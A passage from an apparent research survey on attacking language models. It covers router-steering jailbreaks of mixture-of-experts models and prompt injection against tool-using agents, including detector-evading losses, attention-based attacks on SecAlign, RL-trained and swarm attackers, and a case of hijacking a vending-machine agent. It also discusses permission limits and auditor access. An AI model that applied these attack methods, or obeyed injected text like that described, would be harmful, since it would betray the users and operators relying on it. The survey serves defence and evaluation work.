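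Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count experts or neurons. Refusal could depend on a small share of a model's neurons even if those neurons are scattered across many experts. Refusal also seems to depend on many layers, because disabling those neurons in only the first half of the layers gave an average ASR of 40.8%.

The studies also measured different things. *SAFEX* counted refusals, while Wu and colleagues counted harmful answers and had a person discard gibberish. A model with disabled experts may stop refusing without becoming useful to an attacker. When Xu, Belguith and colleagues applied the *SAFEX* method to seven models, the average attack success rate was 33.3%, and many of the failed responses were nonsense.

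An expert that these methods identify because it is active on plain requests and inactive on jailbreaks may be responding to the style of the text. Fei and colleagues found that the refusal rate of Qwen1.5 depended heavily on which experts they disabled. When they disabled the experts most active on harmful requests, the model still refused 92% of AdvBench requests. It refused only 12% when they also took into account which experts were active during harmful answers and ordinary conversation.

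All these experiments changed the model while it was running. Someone with that much control could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so the results are more useful as evidence about the model than as attacks. Someone without that access can influence the router only through the input.

### Attacks aimed at the router

The router's scores change smoothly with the input, even though its choice of experts doesn't. An attacker with the weights can therefore include those scores in the loss and compute their gradients in the ordinary way. This avoids having to differentiate the choice itself, much as smooth substitutes do in attacks on image defences.

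RouteHijack and Misrouter, the attacks presented in the two papers from May 2026, leave the model unchanged and search for text that steers the router away from experts associated with refusals and towards experts associated with harmful answers. RouteHijack had an average ASR of 69.3% on the seven models that Xu, Belguith and colleagues tested, compared with 21.9% for GCG. It reached 70.6% on Qwen3, where GCG had failed completely.

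It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from routing. Unlike GCG's loss, RouteHijack's also penalises the words that models typically use to begin a refusal. Without this penalty, the average ASR fell to 29.1%, not much above GCG. Without the part that discourages refusal-related experts, it fell to 7.1%, and most models produced largely incoherent text. The two parts seem to work together, but the paper doesn't report a test of the refusal penalty alone, which would show how much the routing parts add.

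The attack worked on Hunyuan without first having its intended effect on the router. The probability of the refusal-related experts had risen slightly just before the model began its answer, yet the attack success rate was 72.2%. Xu, Belguith and colleagues suggest that the routing shifted later, once the model had started to comply. If so, the change in routing may have been partly a result of the harmful answer rather than its cause.

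When RouteHijack targeted half as many experts, its average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 17.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of experts control refusals.

Fei and colleagues tested the two kinds of loss separately on Qwen1.5. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| What the search minimised | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on the desired answer, as in GCG | 76.0 | 63.3 |
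| Loss on routing | 36.0 | 21.7 |
| Both together throughout | 88.0 | 73.3 |
| Routing first, then both | 96.0 | 80.0 |

Taking the router into account helped, but most of the success was possible without it. Routing loss also predicted success poorly across different kinds of attack. Jailbroken, a gradient-free method, reached a lower routing loss on Qwen1.5 than Misrouter, but its attack success rate on AdvBench was 40%, compared with 96% for Misrouter. On Qwen3, Misrouter succeeded on only 2% of AdvBench requests and 5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 70.6% for RouteHijack. Targeting the router is evidently not enough by itself to overcome strong safety training.

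Giving extra safety training to the experts least active on harmful requests cut Misrouter's ASR on AdvBench from 96% to 30%, and making the router favour refusal-related experts cut it to 44%. Fei and colleagues describe the protection from these defences as limited and warn that they may make the model less useful. Xu, Belguith and colleagues propose monitoring the router's scores for unusual patterns, which a provider could do even though its users can't see the scores. They haven't tested this, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could look for inputs that avoid triggering it.

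### Router attacks on vision-language models

Many recent vision-language models have a mixture-of-experts language model behind their vision encoder. Xu, Belguith and colleagues tested three of these models. They built a suffix with RouteHijack using text inputs, added it to a harmful request, and turned the combined text into an image.

| Model | ASR without the attack | ASR with RouteHijack |
| --- | --- | --- |
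| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 7.4% | 49.2% |

These pictures are closer to FigStep's images of text than to jailbreak images made by adjusting pixels. The search never computed a gradient with respect to the image, so neither the vision encoder nor the connector could obstruct the search. The model only had to read the suffix well enough for the words to keep their effect.

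The team concludes that the suffix changed the routing of the visual tokens. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the team compared success rates, not which experts the model selected with and without the suffix. A GCG suffix printed in the same way would have been a useful comparison. If it had worked equally well, the routing objective would not have been responsible for the improvement.

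### Transfer to fine-tuned models and hosted services

Xu, Belguith and colleagues report that RouteHijack suffixes transferred well to models closely related to the ones used to build them. Across five such models, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 27.7% to 61.2%. One of the five, a version of Qwen1.5 trained on code, already answered 88.9% of harmful requests without an attack. The suffixes transferred less well to a version of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, raising its ASR from 0.6% to 27.8%.

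Such transfer doesn't seem to require an attack aimed at the router. A shared origin seems to be enough, as with the fine-tuned dense models discussed earlier. Fei and colleagues built prompts on six open MoE models and tried them on fine-tuned versions. Plain GCG averaged 31% on the original models and 29% on the fine-tuned ones. Misrouter was stronger on both, at 43% and 38%, but it didn't keep a larger share of its success on the fine-tuned models.

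Fei and colleagues then attacked six hosted services. For each service, they used an open MoE model from the same developer as the surrogate. They argue that routing should transfer better than GCG's effect on the output because the router is a simpler part of the model. They also combined Misrouter with FFA, an existing method that needs no surrogate or gradient and disguises a harmful request as a request for a false answer. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench in percent and what the developers have said about each model's design.

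| Service | Design | GCG | Misrouter | FFA | Misrouter and FFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Not disclosed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Qwen-Plus | MoE in the Qwen2.5 version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | MoE in the Qwen2.5 version | 0 | 8 | 20 | 26 |
| Phi-4 | Dense | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | MoE | 0 | 10 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MoE | 0 | 2 | 96 | 96 |

Across both sets of requests, GCG succeeded on 0% to 1.7% of requests to each service, and Misrouter alone succeeded on 0% to 10%. The highest rate, 10% on Mistral, was only 4 percentage points above the rate for the same requests with no attack.

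The paper mainly compares the 39.7% success rate of Misrouter combined with FFA to an average of 20.8% for four existing methods, one of which, GCG, almost always failed. FFA alone averages about 35% over the six services and two sets of requests, and adding Misrouter raises this to about 40%. Judging from the percentages, each set probably had only 50 or 60 requests, so the gain of about 5 points amounts to two or three requests per set on a typical service.

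Fei and colleagues call all six services MoE models, but Microsoft describes Phi-4 as a dense model, which has no router to steer. If the rise from 0% to 10% on Phi-4 isn't chance, it must come from some other effect of the added text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design of GPT-4o mini, which had the largest gain. Alibaba described the Qwen2.5 versions of Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo as MoE models, but it updates the models behind those names, so the versions tested may have been different.

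Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are the clearest tests because their developers describe them as MoE models. Adding Misrouter to FFA raised the ASR on AdvBench by 4 points on Mistral and not at all on DeepSeek. FFA left little room for improvement on either model, so these results don't rule out transfer of routing attacks. But the largest gains came on a dense model and a model of unknown design, so it is hard to attribute them to routing. Fei and colleagues couldn't check their explanation directly because outsiders can't see which experts a hosted model selects.

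Transfer may also be poor because a surrogate and a target from the same developer can have different numbers of experts and can learn to divide the work differently. For example, making Mixtral 8x7B favour two of the eight experts in each layer has no obvious equivalent in a later Mistral model trained separately. Similarly, two image classifiers can compute similar outputs but store information in different internal formats.

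### Why text-only attacks don't need to know about routing

An attacker who uses only the model's output doesn't need the router's gradient or a list of experts. They send a prompt, and the output reflects everything the model did, including any change in which experts ran. In the earlier example, they would try the higher score and find that the output fell by 0.98.

The switch happens only if the change is large enough. If the second score had risen by only 0.05, to 1.95, the first expert would still have been selected and the output would have fallen by 0.01. An attacker who estimates a gradient from very small changes would therefore miss the switch too. A search that replaces whole words or rewrites the prompt makes much larger changes, so it can cross the boundary even if the attacker doesn't know where it is.

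Routing may still make such a search less predictable, because a small edit to a prompt can abruptly change the model's behaviour. A prompt that nearly works may therefore be a less reliable guide to similar prompts. Methods that keep many different candidates should be less affected than methods that improve a single one, although none of these studies tested this.

Text-only attacks have worked on MoE models. FFA succeeded on 83% to 96% of requests to Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whereas GCG suffixes built on related open models almost never worked. Google describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a sparse MoE model too, and the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues always succeeded on it when the agent had no defence.

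## Agents that use tools and read untrusted content

An agent works in a loop. It reads its instructions and the user's request, calls a tool, reads what the tool returns and decides what to do next. Anyone who can place text where a tool will find it can attempt a prompt injection. An attacker with the weights may have a usable gradient through the model, but most of the loop outside the model is ordinary software.

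Return to the user who asks an assistant who else is coming to a networking event. Suppose an attacker has added text to the event's calendar entry to make the assistant email somebody a friendly greeting. The run then has five steps:

1. The assistant reads its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a list of tools and the user's question.
2. It writes a request to the calendar tool.
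3. The calendar program finds the matching entries and returns them as text.
4. The assistant reads the entries, including the planted text, and writes its next message.
5. If that message calls the email tool, the email program sends the greeting. The assistant reads the confirmation and answers the user.

### Where the gradient stops

At step 4, a white-box attacker can use gradients to compute how each planted token affects the assistant's next message. But these gradients depend on everything else the model has read, and the attacker may not know the system prompt, the user's question or the other calendar entries. The attacker can instead minimize the total loss over many plausible contexts, as in the search for a universal suffix. This produces a task-universal attack, which is meant to work whatever the user asks.

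Hofer and colleagues point out that the real context also helps the attacker. It already contains the tool names and the format for calling them, so the planted text doesn't have to supply them.

The planted text can affect the assistant only if the calendar program returns it at step 3. A search tool that returns the five best matches leaves out everything else, as a router does when it selects experts, so an entry in sixth place has no influence on the assistant, whatever it contains. Evaluations often skip this retrieval step. For example, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, assume that the agent has already fetched the attacker's text.

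Software can also change the text before it reaches the model. It may replace special characters, shorten long entries or remove parts of a web page that a browser wouldn't display. The model's tokeniser may then split the resulting text into different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any GCG candidate whose tokens changed after conversion to text and back, and allowed only plain printable characters.

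The probability of an agent's message changes smoothly with the embeddings of the planted text, but the agent's tools act on the message itself, which is a random sample. For example, an email program sends a greeting if the address is right and fails if one character is wrong. Rounding and image compression can be replaced with smooth approximations, but there is no obvious smooth approximation of a program that sends email. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gradient methods designed for a single turn don't directly apply to agents, and it tests only attacks that need no gradients.

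The gradient becomes outdated in later turns. If the assistant asks the user a question before it sends anything, its next decision depends on a reply that didn't exist when the attacker computed the gradient. The attacker could record the conversation and compute a new gradient at the later turn. But different planted text might have led the assistant to ask a different question, which the recorded reply wouldn't answer.

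### Optimising one turn or a whole run

He and colleagues write a run as a sequence of messages and tool results. Let Hₜ be everything the agent has read by turn t, aₜ the message it writes and oₜ what the tools return. Then

chance of a run = product over turns t of p(aₜ | Hₜ) × q(oₜ | a₁ … aₜ)

where p comes from the model and q describes how the tools respond. The attack's chance of success is the total for all the runs in which the greeting goes out.

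GCG handles only a small part of this, raising the probability that the message after the planted text begins with a chosen opening. Suppose it raises the chance that the assistant agrees from 1% to 80%. If the assistant then picks the right tool 70% of the time and fills in the address and message correctly 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 34% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). GCG's loss doesn't help the attacker with the last two steps.

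In principle, an attacker with the weights could also estimate a gradient for the whole run. They would run the agent many times and compute

gradient of the chance of success = average over runs of [success × Σₜ gradient of log p(aₜ | Hₜ)]

where success is 1 if the greeting went out and 0 if it didn't. The tools need no gradient, because the planted text affects what they do only through the assistant's messages. But failed runs contribute nothing to the average, so the estimate is usually zero when successes are very rare.

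Reinforcement learning applies this idea to the weights of an attacker model, so it can optimise for whole runs without access to the target's weights, though it has the same weakness.

### GCG and TAP on the same agents

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, the tree search led by a language model. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office email and files (Workspace), a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging program Slack. They combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the four areas, which gave 80 test cases.

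Both attacks used the agent's first response to the planted text to guide the search, although the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the final state of the simulated environment. GCG's target was a response that opens by announcing the attacker's action in plain words, which worked better than targeting the tool call itself.

| | TAP | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR on Qwen3-4B, known task | 44.6% | 23.0% |
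| ASR on Qwen3-4B, task-universal | 45.2% | 24.1% |
| ASR on GPT-5, known task | 4.5% | Below 1% |
| ASR on GPT-5, task-universal | 4.7% | Below 1% |
| Hours per search, known task | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Hours per search, task-universal | 2.4 | 21.9 |

On Qwen3-4B, GCG did only about half as well as TAP, even though GCG had full access to the weights and TAP saw only the agent's output. The comparison on GPT-5 is less fair because TAP could test its candidates on GPT-5 and refine them using the responses, while the GCG injections came from small open models and had to transfer. The GPT-5 results therefore don't show how well GCG would work with access to GPT-5's own weights, which only OpenAI could test or allow others to test.

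TAP also benefited from using a strong attacker model, GPT-5, to write its injections. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, TAP's attack success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for known tasks and from 45.2% to 10.7% for task-universal attacks. GCG's task-universal rate is more than twice that 10.7%, so TAP's lead over GCG on these attacks depended on GPT-5.

Hofer and colleagues then replaced GCG's gradient with random choices of which tokens to try. On the Slack and Workspace tasks, the random version had an ASR of about 33%, against about 25% for ordinary GCG. It still used the loss to choose between candidates, so it needed access to scores but not weights. This suggests that the gradient helped little even at the one turn where the attacker could compute it. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to a loss too irregular for local slopes to be a useful guide.

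Workspace was an exception to TAP's lead, since task-universal GCG matched or beat TAP there on Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Workspace tasks are more structured, which may suit a token-by-token search and leave less room for persuasion. A plain instruction with no optimisation succeeded about 25% of the time on Slack but almost never on Workspace, so GCG did relatively well where success depended mostly on optimisation. This result comes from only 20 test cases and one small model.

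The results also show that an attack can fail after a first response that looks successful. TAP's judge, which read only that response, identified every real success on Qwen3-4B, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful really were. In the rest, the agent seemed to go along with the attacker but didn't complete the action. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped the attack even when the planted text included an instruction not to ask questions.

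Injections that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. Those that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content, such as a bill with payment instructions, or presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. A filter that detects commands to ignore the user would probably miss them.

Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B transferred to other models. The task-universal injections succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, so expert routing did little to block them. Outside the Qwen family, their highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

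### White-box attacks designed around a defence

White-box attacks have worked better when researchers designed them for a particular defence. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences for agents. Three are meant to detect injections, four change the text the model reads, and one fine-tunes the model to ignore injections. The attacker knew the defence and had white-box access to both the agent and any detector.

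To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues added its loss to the attack's:

loss = α × (loss on the attacker's tool call) + (1 − α) × (loss on the verdict "no attack")

where α sets the balance between the two aims. If the agent and the detector split text into different tokens, the search alternates between the two losses. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% of those optimised against an agent based on Vicuna 7B, and 10% of those optimised against an agent based on Llama 3 8B.

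The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence tested on either agent. Without defences or optimisation, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. On the Llama agent, the adaptive attacks therefore succeeded more than five times as often as the original injections, even with a defence in place.

This is good evidence that white-box attacks can break defended agents, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. The agents used small models, the attacker knew the whole prompt, and Zhan and colleagues scored only the next one or two outputs. When an attack needed stolen data, GPT-4 made up the tool's response. It is also unclear how much the gradient contributed, because a search that used the same losses but picked candidates at random might have done as well.

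Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, attacked StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data it reads. In earlier tests, GCG had succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ but almost never against SecAlign. Pandya and colleagues found that, on average, the loss fell almost as fast with an unguided search as with GCG's gradient-guided one.

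The ASTRA attack therefore uses a different loss, based on attention, which determines how much each token in a language model draws on each earlier token. ASTRA searches for text that makes the model direct its attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern, so ASTRA uses gradients to find the heads where a small change in attention would most affect the chance of the output the attacker wants.

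With up to 25 extra tokens, ASTRA had an attack success rate of 75% on a Mistral model defended by SecAlign and 57% on a Llama 3 model. An attacker with only score access couldn't compute ASTRA's loss, because it depends on the model's internal values. White-box access was therefore an advantage here, though ordinary GCG had failed to exploit it.

Pandya and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the full context, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. They tested models that answer a single prompt, not agents that call tools. Their results show that SecAlign can fail in a single turn, but do not measure how often a complete attack on an agent would succeed.

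### Reinforcement learning on agents

*PISmith* trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning and needs only the target's output. Because successful attacks can be rare, it changes the usual method in two ways. It rewards variety when the attacker's prompts become too similar, and it gives successes more weight when few attempts succeed. In a test on Meta-SecAlign 8B outside the agent setting, the average ASR on a single attempt was 87% with both changes and 5% with the usual method.

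The table gives *PISmith*'s ASR on two agent benchmarks, in percent, for one attempt and for the best of ten. The last column shows the best result on AgentDojo from six fixed templates.

| Target | InjecAgent: one / ten attempts | AgentDojo: one / ten attempts | Best template, AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 99 / 100 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 / 100 | 62 / 78 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 100 / 100 | 64 / 81 | 20 |
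| GPT-5 nano | 95 / 100 | 24 / 38 | 2 |

InjecAgent tests a single decision, while AgentDojo requires the agent to complete the action with the right details. On GPT-5 nano, the single-attempt attack success rate is 95% on InjecAgent and 24% on AgentDojo. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of longer runs. Training the attacker on more varied examples later raised the AgentDojo rate to 52%, so part of the gap came from the attacker's narrow training.

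An attacker can have a high ASR without having found many different weaknesses. In experiments by He and colleagues, *PISmith* and RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker of this kind, kept reusing similar strategies. During training against Qwen3-4B, *PISmith* succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39%. But when the researchers used these attacks to train more resistant agents, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on *PISmith*'s attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

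OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this model trains against several defending agents while they learn to resist it. GPT-Red can edit one tool result or a few unprotected files, test its text on the target agent and read the response. It often also receives token probabilities, which give it score access. Its reward depends on what the target does in the rest of the run.

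OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make a message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a set of scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded less than 4% of the time. Because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this figure may not predict its resistance to a different attacker. On harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the failures may be scoring errors.

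### The Gray Swan competition and agent swarms

In the Gray Swan indirect prompt injection challenge of late 2025, people tried to hijack agents built on many different models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues described the results in 2026 and sorted the successful methods into 27 strategies, which *IterInject* (2026) uses as starting points for an automated attack. Hofer and colleagues cite another of the results, that 95 attacks which worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. The competition also showed only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to injection.

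Newer models resist most of these attacks. When OpenAI reran the human attacks on GPT-5.6, none really succeeded. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They regard older benchmarks with fixed attack texts as saturated, meaning the best models resist nearly every attack in them. But replayed attacks can't adapt to a new model, so these results are weak evidence of what the same people could achieve with new attacks.

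Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a swarm of attacking agents. Sixteen agents in eight teams wrote injections, tried them on the target, and shared notes and their best results. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, or 320 in total. An attack succeeded if the target made a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a chemistry lesson. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) over 100 scenarios, in percent, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

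| Target | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Within 150 queries, three Gemini Flash models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most 1% of scenarios, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13%. A developer who tested only with the weaker attackers would have thought Argon almost immune.

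The test also made the attack easier in several ways. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that Google runs outside its models, and they scored only the turn after the injection. The attacker received partial credit for naming the right tool or getting some of the details right, so it could tell when it was close. The attacker's goals were also harmless, and a model may be more likely to follow a harmless instruction than a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to measure whether a model ignores instructions in its data, not whether it recognises danger.

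A smaller test used 80 AgentDojo cases and left Google's external protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A swarm led by GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 6 cases within 25 queries. The weaker attacker, smaller budget, harmful goals and extra protections could all have contributed to the much lower attack success rate.

Even a strong attacker can overlook a method that works. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an unrestricted attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. The paper's own attacker therefore tries every technique in a published list before refining the ones that fail. It has no access to weights, token probabilities or the system prompt, but it does have the user's task and the agent's visible actions. On Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of the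 listed techniques succeeded at least once.

### Agents that read screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click or type. A white-box attacker can compute part of the gradient for these agents, because the path from the screenshot's pixels to the agent's next message is differentiable, as in other vision-language models. But the attacker usually controls only one region of the page, such as an advertisement or a comment. The browser may resize an image in that region, and the image has no effect if it is off the screen when the agent takes the screenshot. An attacker can average over likely sizes and positions, but must then find one image that works for all of them.

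An attacker without the weights has to rely on transfer, as with other vision-language models. The altered images in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* had some success against a shopping agent built on GPT-4o.

An attacker can also put readable instructions in the picture, as in FigStep. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to do this with an image generator. In some exercises, it changed a banner or a comment on a web page that an agent saw through screenshots. In others, it replaced an image the agent had retrieved, but had to keep the facts the user needed. It produced, for example, a realistic coffee shop receipt with the attacker's web address worked into the design. GPT-Red could revise its images based on the agent's responses, so the attack didn't require knowledge of how the software displayed the picture.

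### How permissions limit the damage

An attack's ASR doesn't measure how much harm a success causes. That depends on what the agent has permission to do. In the calendar example, the same planted text could have very different results:

| What the assistant may do | What a successful injection could cause |
| --- | --- |
| Read the calendar and answer the user | A false answer |
| Also draft emails for the user to approve | A harmful email, if the user approves it |
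| Also send emails to the user's contacts | Unwanted messages to those contacts in the user's name |
| Also send emails to anyone | A leak to the attacker of anything the assistant can read |

Software outside the model can enforce these limits. If the assistant has no tool for sending email and no other way to reach the network, no planted text can make it send one, even if the attacker has the model's weights. Unlike a component that only hides a gradient, this restriction leaves no successful input for the attacker to find.

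Asking for the user's approval can help because the user may otherwise see nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues rewarded their attacker, AutoInject, for letting the agent finish both the user's task and the attacker's. GPT-5 nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under this attack and 80.4% without it. In the calendar example, the user would get a correct list of guests and might never notice the extra email.

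How well a limit on an agent's actions works depends on what it restricts. The vending machine's software allowed no price below $0.50, which limited what GPT-Red could do, but a minimum equal to the cost of each item would have prevented most of the loss. In one of Hofer and colleagues' successful attacks on GPT-5, a fake bill split the payment into three parts because of a limit on each transfer. GPT-5 questioned the account number and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. A daily limit on total payments would be harder to get around.

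Some designs base permissions on where information came from. Kurakin and colleagues mention FIDES, which does this with information-flow control. It labels data by source and can block an action that depends on untrusted text, such as sending an email to an address that came from a calendar entry. But a user might reasonably ask the assistant to email everyone listed in the entry, so a strict rule would also block useful work.

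Limiting each tool separately can still leave dangerous combinations. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. An assistant that can both read private files and send messages can leak data, even though either permission alone might be safe.

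## What access an evaluator needs

An outside evaluator of a closed model faces the same obstacles as an attacker. Without the weights, they can't run GCG on the model, and a suffix built on a surrogate may fail even if the closed model is easy to break. The company can give an evaluator the access they need without giving it to everyone else.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should give auditors more than black-box access when an audit has to be thorough. Its argument depends on what future attackers will be able to do, what black-box tests miss and what internal tests add.

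Future attackers may have the weights. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked, and Meta released the weights of Llama 2. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how models withstand fine-tuning and similar changes, states that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones. Attackers may also find better methods. SecAlign, for example, withstood ordinary GCG almost completely, but ASTRA broke it.

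Black-box tests can miss weaknesses because evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. An evaluator who sees only outputs also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Internal tests can in principle put a limit on how badly a model will behave. Someone who can feed any embeddings into a model can also feed in the embeddings of real tokens, so

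lowest loss over all embeddings ≤ lowest loss over all prompts of the same length

If an evaluator could prove that no sequence of embeddings of a given length brings the loss below 5, that would also rule out every text prompt of that length. In practice, evaluators only have the results of a search, and a failed attack on either embeddings or text does not prove that the model is safe.

### How well tampering predicts other attacks

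*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how useful such tests are by comparing attacks that change a model's input with tampering, which changes its weights or activations.

The team used eight unlearning methods to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added a public model made with one of the same methods, for 65 in total. They attacked every version with five input attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six kinds of tampering, including pruning (removing some of the weights) and fine-tuning. Each attack had to work on any question, so that it would bring back knowledge instead of forcing one particular answer.

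The table shows accuracy, in percent, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Random guessing gives about 25%. For each method, it shows the version that best combined unlearning with general ability.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting, used in Circuit Breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
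| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning in at most 16 steps, with 128 examples or fewer. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted fine-tuning, but its models often did not write fluently.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar input attack could achieve, but this isn't guaranteed. On the original Llama, for example, the best input attack did better than any tampering.

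A cautious estimate can still be a poor guide to which model is safer. RMU held up better under tampering than any other method in the table except TAR, yet input attacks recovered more from it than from representation rerouting or RepNoise. Milder tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on harmless text, was a better guide because its success correlated with that of input attacks. These two kinds also correlated, less strongly, with the institute's private attack. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict a model's worst result under input attacks. Including tampering among the four raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

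They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine existing versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two. Tampering results did correlate well with those of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by Haize Labs. All of these models derive from one model with 8 billion weights, and the 65 unlearned versions come from only eight methods, so the evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests.

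### Objections to white-box evaluation

Gradients often add little to attacks on text. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2024 that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and the evidence has grown since. For instance, TAP did about twice as well as GCG on a small agent, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested without using gradients.

This objection is much weaker for images. Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak every vision-language model they attacked individually, but the images failed on nearly all other models, so an evaluator who had only surrogates would have found almost nothing. With the weights, an evaluator can also fine-tune a model, read its activations or steer its attention, as ASTRA does. For text, these uses are a better reason to ask for white-box access than GCG is.

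Internal tests can also reveal failures that no user could cause. Input attacks raised the accuracy of the model with representation rerouting by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. The hazardous knowledge is evidently still in the model, which matters if the weights leak or somebody finds a much better prompt. But if the company keeps the weights secret and doesn't offer fine-tuning, its customers can't tamper with the model as the evaluator did. A company that ignored this difference might hold back a reasonably safe product, or adopt a method like TAR that makes the model much less useful.

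*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system behaves in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and warns that stronger access carries more risk, but does not settle when an auditor needs more. Its position is therefore compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues recommend.

The main risk of giving evaluators internal access is a leak of the weights or of trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which the weights stay on the company's servers and evaluators run their computations there through an interface. This can still leak weights if the interface returns too much. Suppose it returns both the vector h that enters a layer and the product Wh, where W is the layer's weight matrix. If h has 4,096 entries, an evaluator who collects 4,096 linearly independent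 examples can solve for all of W.

A company can instead host evaluators in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Contracts can add penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what.

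### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
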